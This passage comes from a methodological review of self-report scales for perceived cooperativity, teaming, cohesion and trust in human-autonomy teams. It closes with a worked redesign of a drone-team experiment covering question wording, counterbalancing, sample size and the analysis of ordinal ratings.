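| Teaming perception, all items | 4.5 | 4.3 | 3.3 |
| Team subscale | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
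| Partner subscale | 4.4 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| Self subscale | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.6 |

Both questionnaires clearly separated the two agents. The gap in cooperativity was about 1.2 standard deviations, very large for a rating. The researchers had predicted this gap because they expected people to find the learned agent's play harder to interpret.

The comparison with human partners is less convincing. Attig and colleagues conclude that both scales separated all three partners in the expected order, but the human partner's lead over the rule-based agent was small for cooperativity (p = .021) and not statistically significant for teaming. Players also learned whether their partner was a person after the games but before they filled in the questionnaires, so some may have rated a human partner higher for being human. The researchers report no test of measurement invariance between the human and agent versions,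 so a 4 may not mean the same in both. The last two problems affect the comparison between the two agents much less, because players knew that both were machines.

On the Self subscale, people rated their own cooperation at about 4.6 whether their partner was good or poor. Attig and colleagues suggest that people may flatter themselves, or that Hanabi gives players no real choice about whether to cooperate. Either way, including these three items hides part of the difference between agents. The average of the Team and Partner subscales falls by 1.55 points from the rule-based agent to the learned one, but the average of all three subscales falls by only about 1.07. The Self items also had low internal consistency in Hanabi, with alphas of 0.37 to 0.50. Alphas were somewhat higher with the chatbots (0.57 to 0.78), where people could choose how much effort to put in.

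The factor analyses mostly support treating cooperativity as one attribute. The exception was the chatbot that supplied sources without being asked. For that chatbot, the comparative fit index was only 0.80, below the common minimum of 0.90, and a second index was also in the unacceptable range. People may have seen it as cooperative in some ways but not in others, and a single score would hide that difference. For the trip planner, the comparative fit index was 0.89, just below the minimum.

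The researchers describe eight samples, but these come from three groups of people, most of whom rated several partners. They also used the same data to choose the 14-item version and to show that it fitted better than the 15-item one. A scale nearly always looks better on the data used to improve it, so the final version still needs testing on new people.

The exploratory analysis of the teaming items did not produce the three intended subscales. It grouped the Team items with two about the partner's contribution, and it separated the items about supporting the partner from those about putting aside one's own goals. Attig and colleagues kept their original subscales because these fitted about equally well overall and were easier to interpret. That choice is reasonable, but it means the subscales are based as much on theory as on the data.

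Respondents' confidence in their answers averaged 7 out of 10. They were least sure whether the agent had realised that its approach differed from theirs, which is the item the researchers dropped. They were also unsure about "The agent put aside its goals in favor of me", which remains in the Teaming Perception Scale. In Hanabi both players have the same goal, and people have no obvious way to find out whether a card-playing program has any others. The item might make more sense for a delivery robot that gives up its own route to help a colleague.

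### Do people tell cooperativity from competence?

Perceived cooperativity had an average correlation of 0.74 with perceived competence, and 0.84 when the partner was human. Attig and colleagues expected a strong relationship because an incompetent partner can rarely help much. They predicted weaker relationships with perceived warmth and usefulness, but these averaged 0.57 and 0.53, which are still strong correlations for ratings. They acknowledge that common method bias may have inflated the figures, because people answered everything in one sitting.

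The two new questionnaires overlap with each other too. For the rule-based agent in Hanabi, the cooperativity score and the Team subscale correlated at 0.83. Correcting that figure for attenuation, with the alphas of 0.94 and 0.88 as estimates of reliability, gives

0.83 ÷ √(0.94 × 0.88) ≈ 0.91

So the players hardly distinguished between finding the agent cooperative and feeling that they were on a team with it. In the chatbot study, the same calculation gives 0.70 to 0.76, which leaves more room for two separate constructs. Researchers who use both questionnaires for a short game may therefore be measuring nearly the same thing twice, though this is probably not true for chatbots.

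A general impression that the agent was good could produce high ratings of competence, cooperativity and teaming. To show that the questionnaires measure something more specific, researchers would have to change one feature of an agent and leave the others alone. They could, for example, compare two equally accurate drones, only one of which keeps the operator informed. If ratings on the communication items differed between the drones and ratings on the dependability item did not, that would show that people were judging specific features.

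Criterion validity is the largest gap. Attig and colleagues leave it to future work, and suggest comparing the ratings with task performance, error rates and whether people follow or override an AI's suggestions. Hanabi ends with a score, so a first comparison should be easy. The correlation might well be weak, as it was for the teamwork ratings in the larger Hanabi experiment by Siu and colleagues. That would confirm that nobody should use the scales as a substitute for measuring performance, though they could still be valid measures of cooperativity.

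### A cohesion scale tested on Star Wars clips

The US Army's cohesion scale has had more demanding tests, with more mixed results. Neubauer, Lakhmani and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Cohesion in Human-Autonomy Teams*, adapted 134 items from questionnaires for human teams. Berg and colleagues' paper covers two parts of the same project. An expert review reduced the list to 82 items on 13 aspects of cohesion, including morale, pride, shared language and complementarity (members' skills making up for one another's weaknesses).

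Real human-autonomy teams were scarce, and the pandemic ruled out laboratory work. The researchers therefore had 294 cadets at the US Military Academy watch short clips from the animated series *Star Wars: The Clone Wars*, in which people and robots worked together well or badly. The cadets read instructions to imagine being on such a team, and rated the team after each clip.

The comparison is clever because the researchers knew in advance which teams were supposed to be cohesive, but no cadet worked with a machine. One retained item is the statement that teammates rely on the respondent for skills they lack, which is hard to rate for a team the respondent has only seen in a cartoon.

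The questionnaires were also very long. Cadets rated the 82 items twice and an older ten-item cohesion scale 18 times, so each of them faced

82 × 2 + 10 × 18 = 344 questions

plus others on personality, mood and video games. Nearly a quarter of the cadets rated the badly functioning teams as highly as the good ones, or higher. Neubauer and colleagues suspect that many were not paying attention, but they kept these answers in the analysis. Cadets who reported more negative feelings at the start also gave the cohesive teams higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.36. That is an odd result if the ratings reflect the clips, though people who tick high numbers on every questionnaire would produce it.

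According to the researchers' summary, nine items passed: four on complementarity, three on morale, one on leadership and one on the team's belief in its own abilities. The cadets rated the badly functioning teams 1.35 standard deviations lower than the cohesive teams on complementarity and 1.61 lower on morale, so those items detected the difference they were meant to.

Some of the nine have weaker support than the summary table suggests. Items had to show measurement invariance between clips of good and bad teams, rather than between human and machine teammates. According to the detailed results, the item on the team's abilities ("The team learns from challenges they face") failed one stage of this test, but the summary table lists it as a pass. The table also gives that group of items an effect size of 1.509, the same figure the text reports for shared language, so it may have been copied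 into the wrong row.

Leadership was measured with a single item, so it could not have failed the final stage. Any difference in people's starting points can be modeled as a real difference in leadership, which leaves the fit the same whatever the data.

The complementarity items fitted acceptably at each stage, but the fit was noticeably worse once the researchers required each item to have the same loading for both kinds of team. The chi-square statistic, which measures misfit, rose from 14.58 to 24.99, an increase of 10.41 with four degrees of freedom (p of about .03). Neubauer and colleagues had written that a significant change could be a reason to remove items. The three morale items don't have this problem. They overlapped with an older measure of commitment to the task, but only for the cohesive teams.

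The researchers used the older scale as their criterion, but its published three-factor structure did not fit the data on any of the 18 occasions, and they had to cut it to six items. The catalogue in *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* records that the scale's developers validated it but did not assess its reliability. Their validation evidently did not carry over to this study's setting, in which cadets watched robots.

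Even a sound version would not have provided criterion validity in the sense used here, because it is another rating by the same person. It is better seen as a test of convergent validity, and the results are modest. Complementarity and morale correlated at 0.22 to 0.49 with the two remaining parts of the older scale, correlations that the report's discussion describes as strong. The new social cohesion items correlated slightly less with the older social items than with the older task items. One would expect the opposite if both sets of social items measured the same thing.

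Neubauer and colleagues dropped the items closest to effectiveness, including "Our team accomplished assigned tasks to the best of their ability". Together with two similar statements, this item had excellent reliability, with an omega of at least 0.90 for both kinds of team, but the loadings differed between good and bad teams. When a team fails, some people may read such a statement as about effort and others as about the outcome. Neubauer and colleagues regard the remaining nine items as a step towards a final scale, and recommend a new criterion and a sample of perhaps more than 500 people.

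### Expectations of a new AI colleague

In a doctoral dissertation at Northwestern University, *Leading Teams in the Digital Age*, Larson (2021) developed scales for a different situation, in which an AI joins an existing human team. The central idea is transactive memory, a team's shared knowledge of who knows what. One scale covers people's expectations of an AI teammate's performance, expertise and independence. Others cover the group's feelings towards the AI and how far members had to rethink their roles once it arrived. Larson also adapted existing transactive memory items to measure how specialised and credible people found the AI.

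Larson tested the items on 365 online workers. Each watched a video of one of eight machines, which included the commercial robot Pepper, IBM's Watson and a droid from a *Star Wars* film, and imagined that it was about to join a team they had once belonged to. The first versions of the scales had alphas of 0.70 to 0.97, and Larson shortened most of them by removing items that correlated poorly with the rest.

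That procedure can show that items correlate, but factor analysis is needed to test whether they form the intended number of factors. Larson also kept some weakly correlated items that seemed important to the construct, reasoning that people who were only imagining an AI teammate might not be able to make sense of them. This is sensible for a new scale, but those items are supported only by the researcher's opinion until people with real experience of AI teammates answer them.

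Larson then used the scales in a laboratory experiment with 149 people in 63 teams. Each team did problem-solving and creative tasks without an AI and then with one called Vero, which was really a hidden person following a script. The experiment included hypotheses about team performance, so the scales have at least been tested against external outcomes. But those hypotheses were about how teams adapt. A team may score high on the scale for rethinking roles because the AI was useless or because it was so useful that everyone's job changed.

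### Scales for researchers who use AI

Two scales published in February 2026 have a stronger statistical design because they were developed and tested on separate data. The respondents were staff and students at 16 English-medium universities in mainland China, Hong Kong and Macau. Answers from 344 people were used to identify the factors, which were then tested on two other groups, of 344 and 447.

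One of the scales covers the dynamics of collaboration with AI and comes in four versions, with two to five factors. The other has five items on how much generative AI augments a person's research. This second scale is closer to measuring effectiveness, but it covers how much a tool helps one person rather than how effective a team is. The drone study's end-of-study question had the same limitation. The items about research also wouldn't apply to drone operators, so anyone who adapted the scales to a drone mission would have to validate them again.

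### Trust questionnaires and the perception of a teammate

Trust has far more questionnaires than any other construct in this field. *Sensitivity of Self-Report Measures of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* tested existing trust surveys for sensitivity. If operators gave the same survey answers after a drone started mislabelling targets, a researcher could not tell whether their trust had stayed the same or the survey had failed to detect a change. The same volume of conference proceedings contains a corrigendum to the study.

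A trust questionnaire can be sensitive even when it's unclear what it measures. In *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*, Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024) examined how the constructs behind established trust scales relate to each other and found two distinct ones. Two laboratories using different scales could therefore both report that trust rose but be describing different changes.

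The 12-item Trust in Automation Scale, one of the most common scales, is also too long to repeat often during a mission. It now has a three-item version, which its developers tested by changing how trustworthy an AI system was. Because the longer scale was already established, researchers could check how much they lost by shortening it. Measures of perceived effectiveness have had no comparable development.

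Military interest is one reason measures of trust are ahead of measures of effectiveness. In 2023 the US Department of Defense set up a centre to measure calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how trustworthy a system is. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes work that the US Army's Armaments Center did as part of that effort. Measuring calibration requires comparing trust ratings with a measure of the system's actual trustworthiness. A comparable programme for effectiveness would compare effectiveness ratings with results.

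The autonomous agent teammate-likeness scale measures whether people see an agent as a teammate or a tool. The scores help interpret answers to questions about "our team", but they don't show by themselves how effective the team is, because people can see a clumsy robot as a teammate and an excellent route planner as a tool.

### Near neighbours of effectiveness

Cooperativity, cohesion and trust may all help a team succeed, but each can be high when the team fails. For example, a rescue robot could deserve a high cooperativity rating for keeping its medic informed and responding to every instruction, yet still be too slow to reach anyone alive. The Teaming Perception Scale item "The agent contributed to achieving the common goal" comes a little closer to measuring effectiveness, but an agent can contribute a great deal even if the team never reaches its goal.

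None of these questionnaires combines several items to measure whether the whole team, including people and machines, achieved a stated goal. They also lack a separate, validated score for coordination in teams with a machine. The Perceived Cooperativity Scale includes coordination among its eight underlying characteristics, but counts it only as part of the total score.

A questionnaire on effectiveness would also need the evidence that is scarcest for related questionnaires. Researchers would have to compare its scores with measured performance, test it on people who have actually worked with an agent, and show that ratings of human and machine teammates are comparable. Independent groups would then have to repeat the work, because nearly all the evidence on the related questionnaires comes from the people who wrote them.

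In the table, the number of people refers to the studies in which the developers tested the items.

| Questionnaire | What it measures | People | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived Cooperativity Scale | How cooperative the partner seemed | 409 | High reliability; large difference between two agents | Strong overlap with perceived competence; no test against performance |
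| Teaming Perception Scale | The feeling of being a team | 276 | Large difference between the same two agents | Self subscale hardly changes; no test against performance |
| US Army cohesion scale | Cohesion, mainly morale and complementary skills | 294 | Lower ratings for badly functioning teams | Cadets watched clips and worked with no machine; poor criterion |
| Northwestern scales | How a team adapts to an AI newcomer | 365 | Later use in an experiment with 63 teams | Imagined teammates; items chosen without factor analysis |
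| Collaboration scales of February 2026 | Working with AI in academic research | 1,135 | Factors tested on two new groups | About individual research, not a team's mission |

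## How should a study measure perceived effectiveness now?

None of the newer questionnaires covers whether a human-autonomy team achieved its goal, so a researcher who wants that rating still has to write at least one question. The answers are much easier to interpret if the researcher states exactly what the question is about, tests the question on a few people first, and records performance on the same missions. A redesign of Rebensky and colleagues' drone experiment, with the same four versions of the software, illustrates these steps.

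### Deciding what to measure and whose view counts

*Sphere* (2025) is a template for describing evaluations of human-AI systems. Its five headings cover what researchers are evaluating, how, with which participants, when, and how they validate the evaluation. In a study of team ratings, researchers also need to decide whose judgement counts.

The redesign defines perceived effectiveness as the operator's judgement of how accurate the team's map was. Map accuracy is a better main measure than route choice because each mission has 26 targets to score, whereas the route is only scored once, as right or wrong. Researchers should still record the route, because the mission's purpose is to find a safe one.

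The simulator already has an answer key for the map, so this study doesn't need outside judges. For studies that do, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) recommends hiding from the graders which condition produced each piece of work, shuffling the order and checking that the graders agree.

Kelly and colleagues also recommend choosing one primary outcome before collecting data. With five outcomes and four versions of the software, a researcher can make 30 pairwise comparisons. At the usual threshold of p < .05, one or two would probably look significant even if the versions were identical. The primary analysis in the redesign compares rated effectiveness with advice to rated effectiveness with consent, the pair that differed most in the original study.

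### Four questions for the drone operator

A question about team effectiveness should name the team's members. In *Is it me or is it us*, an experiment with 94 people, participants felt more like part of a team when the agent had partial autonomy than when it had none. "Our team" may therefore mean different things in different versions of the same task. *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems* (2021) deals with this by defining "team" as the human-robot team, and its questionnaire has separate items on the robot's contribution and the operator's.

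After each mission, operators in the redesign would answer four questions:

1. "How effective was the team (you and the four drones) at making an accurate map in this mission?" (1 = not at all effective, 5 = extremely effective, or "I could not tell")
2. "Out of every 100 targets, how many do you think the team labelled correctly?"
3. "How often did the drones' reports reach you when you had time to deal with them?" (1 = never, 5 = always, or "Does not apply")
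4. "How much did the drones help you to label targets?" (1 = not at all, 5 = a great deal, or "Does not apply")

A single effectiveness item is reasonable here because the question is concrete and operators have to answer it many times. *Sensitivity of trust scales in the face of errors* (2022) offers some support: a single trust item detected distinct breaks in trust about as well as two longer questionnaires. However, a distinct break in trust is easier to detect than the difference between advice and consent.

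The second question uses the same unit as the performance score, so researchers can use it to measure bias. The third covers only one part of coordination, but operators can answer it without deciding whether a drone "works to" coordinate. A study mainly about coordination would need several such items, perhaps asked only once per version to save time. The fourth measures the drones' help separately from the team's success, unlike the original end-of-study question.

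The wording has to stay the same for every version and every mission. If researchers discover a serious fault halfway through, Kelly and colleagues advise them to report both the original and the revised analysis.

### What a missing answer can reveal

Operators who could not rate coordination in the original study had to pick a number or leave the item blank. Chita-Tegmark and colleagues, in *Can You Trust Your Trust Measure?* (2021), let people mark questions about trust in robots as not applicable, and up to 46.6% did so for a single item. Average trust scores did not shift, but these items also drew more answers at the midpoint of the scale. Some people who chose the midpoint may have meant that the question did not apply, and a researcher would misread their answers as moderate trust. They also recommend an option for people who don't have enough information to answer.

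In the redesign, anyone who chooses "Does not apply" would then pick a reason: there was nothing to coordinate, drones can't do this, or the question is unclear. The extra click should also discourage people from using the option to finish sooner.

The pattern of these answers can help show why people didn't give a rating. If people choose "Does not apply" equally often for all four versions, the problem is probably the question itself. If they choose it mainly for the veto version, that version may have removed the thing they were supposed to rate. Blanks that become more common towards the end of the session suggest fatigue. When comparing two versions, researchers should use only the people who rated both.

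### Asking at the right moment

Operators should rate effectiveness as soon as a mission ends. The original study's questionnaire listed stress, workload, trust and communication before team effectiveness. Describing a mission as stressful may lead an operator to rate the team lower, so the redesign puts effectiveness first.

Operators should also answer before they see the score, or they may just repeat it. The redesign withholds all scores until the end of the session, because learning the result of one mission could change how people judge the next. The ratings therefore describe what operators believe without feedback. To study the effect of feedback, a researcher could show the score after the last mission and ask the question again.

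For each mission, the simulator should log when a drone took each photograph and when the operator opened and confirmed the event. It should also log the drone's label, the final label and the correct label. For each photograph the operator took by hand, it should record whether the photograph captured a target the drones had missed, so that researchers don't mistake useful corrections for signs of distrust. Ratings and logs from the same mission need the same participant and mission numbers so that researchers can match them.

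### Finding out how people understand the questions

In a cognitive interview, people explain how they understood a question and reached their answer. Patel-Syed, Becker and colleagues (2024), in *What do you think it means?*, describe four stages: understanding the question, recalling what happened, forming a judgement and choosing a response. An interviewer can ask about each one:

- Understanding: "Who did you count as the team?"
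- Recall: "Which moments in the mission did you think of?"
- Judgement: "How sure are you that the map was accurate?"
- Response: "Why did you choose 4 instead of 5?"

Even five to ten interviews of 15 to 30 minutes can be informative. The interviewer should wait until the mission is over, because talking during the flight would add to the operator's workload.

*Thinking-aloud methodology applied to health questionnaire development and validation* (Tasson, Bonato and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 studies in which people thought aloud while answering health questionnaires. The reviewers found no agreed way to run or analyse such interviews. Of the 84 studies that described their methods fully, half of them changed, added or deleted items. This suggests that interviews often uncover problems, but it does not show that the new items were better. Nearly two-thirds of the 84 held only one round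 of interviews, which left no chance to test a revision.

For the drone questions, researchers could interview eight people after they fly the consent and veto versions, and try the revised questions on eight others. A pilot with about 20 more people could test the whole session, including a version that deliberately delays the drones' reports. If ratings on the third question aren't lower in that version, the question isn't ready. The pilot would also show whether too many people choose the top rating and how long the questions take.

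### Eight missions for each operator

Having the same people fly every version creates order effects. People improve with practice, get tired and compare each version with the last one. The original study rotated the order. If the rotation simply moved the first version to the end each time, consent would nearly always have followed advice. These four orders avoid that problem, because every version follows every other version exactly once:

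| Group | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Manual | Advice | Veto | Consent |
| 2 | Advice | Consent | Manual | Veto |
| 3 | Consent | Veto | Advice | Manual |
| 4 | Veto | Manual | Consent | Advice |

Each operator would then fly the four versions again in reverse order. Every version would have the same average position in the session, so steady improvement or growing tiredness would affect all four equally. The study should also rotate the eight maps between versions, in case some maps are easier than others.

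This does not remove every order effect. For example, advice may seem worse after consent, while consent seems no different after advice. As a check, researchers can compare only each operator's first mission, but with so few ratings they would detect only large differences.

Operators' expectations can also affect their answers. Experts interviewed for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) listed expectation effects among the challenges of testing how AI affects human performance. The redesign therefore gives the versions neutral names, such as Red and Blue, instead of "manual" and "veto", and operators practise with all four versions. Messages in the advice and consent versions use the same verb, so that these two versions differ only in whether the software preselects the label.

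The session would take 90 minutes: 10 for instructions, 12 for practice, 40 for missions, 8 for the short questions, 8 in total for the workload questionnaires after each of the last four missions, 5 for a break and 7 for final comments. Each person would give 32 answers to the short questions and 24 workload ratings.

### How many operators?

The sample size should depend on the smallest difference that would affect a decision. Suppose the developers would choose consent over advice only if operators rated it at least 0.4 points higher. Suppose also that the difference between a person's average ratings of the two versions has a standard deviation of 1.0 across operators. Kelly and colleagues recommend a threshold of p < .005 for new claims about the effects of AI. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at that threshold, the study needs about

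(2.81 + 0.84)² × (1.0 ÷ 0.4)² ≈ 83 people

The 2.81 comes from the threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. Because researchers must estimate the standard deviation from the sample, a small correction raises the number to 88. Recruiting 96 would allow for eight people dropping out. With the usual threshold of .05, 52 would be enough. But if the standard deviation is 1.2, the stricter threshold requires about 124 people, so researchers should calculate the sample size for several plausible standard deviations.

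Researchers should also decide beforehand whom to exclude, especially if the exclusion rule depends on an outcome, as the original study's rule depended on trust. Kelly and colleagues recommend registering such rules in advance and reporting the results with and without the exclusions.

### Analysing the ratings

All the numbers in this table are invented. They illustrate the results 88 operators might produce if each flew every version twice, for 176 missions per version.

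| Invented results | Manual | Advice | Consent | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets labelled correctly | 82% | 83% | 88% | 87% |
| Missions with a wrong route | 14 | 9 | 7 | 19 |
| Effectiveness rated 1 | 6 | 8 | 4 | 20 |
| Rated 2 | 24 | 28 | 14 | 30 |
| Rated 3 | 62 | 60 | 44 | 30 |
| Rated 4 | 64 | 60 | 78 | 46 |
| Rated 5 | 16 | 16 | 34 | 46 |
| "I could not tell" | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Average rating | 3.35 | 3.28 | 3.71 | 3.40 |
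| "Does not apply" on the timing question | 9 | 7 | 6 | 61 |

The average ratings hide how much opinions varied. Manual and veto have nearly the same average, but most people rated manual near the middle, while many rated veto very high or very low. Similarly, AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* warns that average performance can mask rare but severe failures. Veto nearly matches consent on targets but has more than twice as many wrong routes.

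The main analysis should use a model for ordered categories, because the gaps between ratings may not be equal. Such a model assumes that each person has an underlying opinion and estimates how favourable it must be before the person chooses a 4 rather than a 3, or a 5 rather than a 4. It often also assumes that a better version shifts everyone's opinion by a similar amount.

That assumption holds for advice and consent. Operators rated consent 4 or 5 on 112 missions and lower on 62, so the odds of a 4 or 5 are 112 ÷ 62 = 1.81. For advice the odds are 76 ÷ 96 = 0.79, so they are 2.3 times as high with consent. The odds of a 5 are 2.4 times as high with consent, and the odds of at least a 3 are 2.3 times as high, so one odds ratio can describe the whole shift. The assumption fails for manual and veto. The odds of a 5 are 3.6 times as high with veto as with manual, but the odds of at least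 a 3 are only half as high. The model for that comparison must allow opinions to be more spread out for one version than for the other.

Researchers also need to know whether an operator gives higher ratings to missions that went better. In its simplest form, the model is

rating = operator's usual rating + effect of the version + *b* × (mission score − operator's average score with that version) + random error

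Suppose an operator scores 80% and 90% on the two consent missions and rates them 3 and 4. The scores are 5 points below and above the operator's average of 85%, and the rating rises by one point when the score rises by 10. The model estimates *b* from all operators' pairs of missions. Since both missions in a pair use the same version, a general liking for consent cannot create the relationship between score and rating. This is the main reason for flying each version twice. The ordered-category model can include the same terms.

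### Reading three patterns of results

With these invented numbers, accuracy is 5 points higher with consent than with advice, and the average rating is 0.43 higher, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.22 to 0.64 assuming a standard deviation of 1.0. Consent is probably the better version, and operators think so too, but the difference in ratings could be less than 0.4, the smallest difference that matters to the developers.

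Greater accuracy may not be why operators preferred consent. If a rating rises by 0.02 for each extra percentage point of accuracy (*b* = 0.02), the 5-percentage-point gain in accuracy would explain only about 0.10 of the 0.43-point rise in ratings. Lower effort might explain much of the rest, and the workload ratings could help to test this. However, 0.10 may be too low, because random variation in mission scores makes *b* look smaller than it is.

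Now suppose that the ratings had risen but accuracy with consent was also 83%, and the confidence interval ruled out a gain of more than two points. The researcher could report that operators believed consent was more effective, but not that it was. If operators also corrected fewer of the drones' wrong labels, the higher ratings would be a warning sign. If they corrected as many and reported less effort, consent might still be worth choosing because people would be more willing to use it.

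Accuracy rises by 5 points from manual to veto, but the average rating rises by only 0.05. Before concluding that ratings stayed the same, the researcher should check that the confidence interval for the difference excludes 0.4 in either direction. Operators' estimates of the percentage labelled correctly can help explain the result. If the estimates rose, operators noticed the gain but based their ratings partly on something else, such as losing control. If not, they probably missed the gain. In either case, the low ratings are a reason to interview people who disliked veto, but not evidence that it failed to improve the map.

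### Is all this worth the cost?

The redesign would take 144 hours of participants' time, plus the pilot. In *Top Ten Recommendations for the Development and Assessment of AI Systems*, Hoffman, Jalaeian and colleagues (2022) recall a senior US official saying that the military had lost enthusiasm for experiments because many cost too much, took too long and produced data that were already obsolete. They recommend small studies of specific hypotheses, and argue that if 10 participants show no clear gain, something is very wrong with the design.

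This is good advice for finding large improvements. If a new version raises ratings by one standard deviation of the differences between versions, a study of 10 people has about an 80% chance of detecting it at the .05 threshold. If the difference is 0.4 standard deviations, as in the drone example, the chance is only about 20%. A study of 10 people can help to reject a poor design early, but it is too small to choose between advice and consent.

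Hoffman and colleagues also insist on including experienced practitioners, but few laboratories could recruit 88 experienced drone operators. A practical compromise is to run the main experiment with trained novices, add about ten working operators, and report the two groups separately.

Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that smaller research teams may struggle to meet their guidelines, and nobody has tested whether following them improves research. But a sample of 88 is not unusual. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with experts had from fewer than 20 to nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110.

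Researchers can save time and still keep the most useful safeguards. Testing only advice and consent would halve the number of missions and shorten the session to about 50 minutes, although the study would still need 88 people. Researchers could cut the workload questionnaire next. The SafeTeam Consortium's *Human-Machine Collaboration in Operations and Performance Monitoring* (2025), a guide from an EU-funded aviation project, can help them choose what else to keep because it lists the time, expertise and equipment that each measure requires. It also advises considering whether a measure interferes with the task, which is a good reason not to ask questions during a five-minute mission.

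It takes almost no extra effort to name the team's members, add a "Does not apply" option and ask about effectiveness first. A laboratory that can recruit only 20 participants can still do all three and publish each person's ratings and scores, so that other researchers can combine them with their own.
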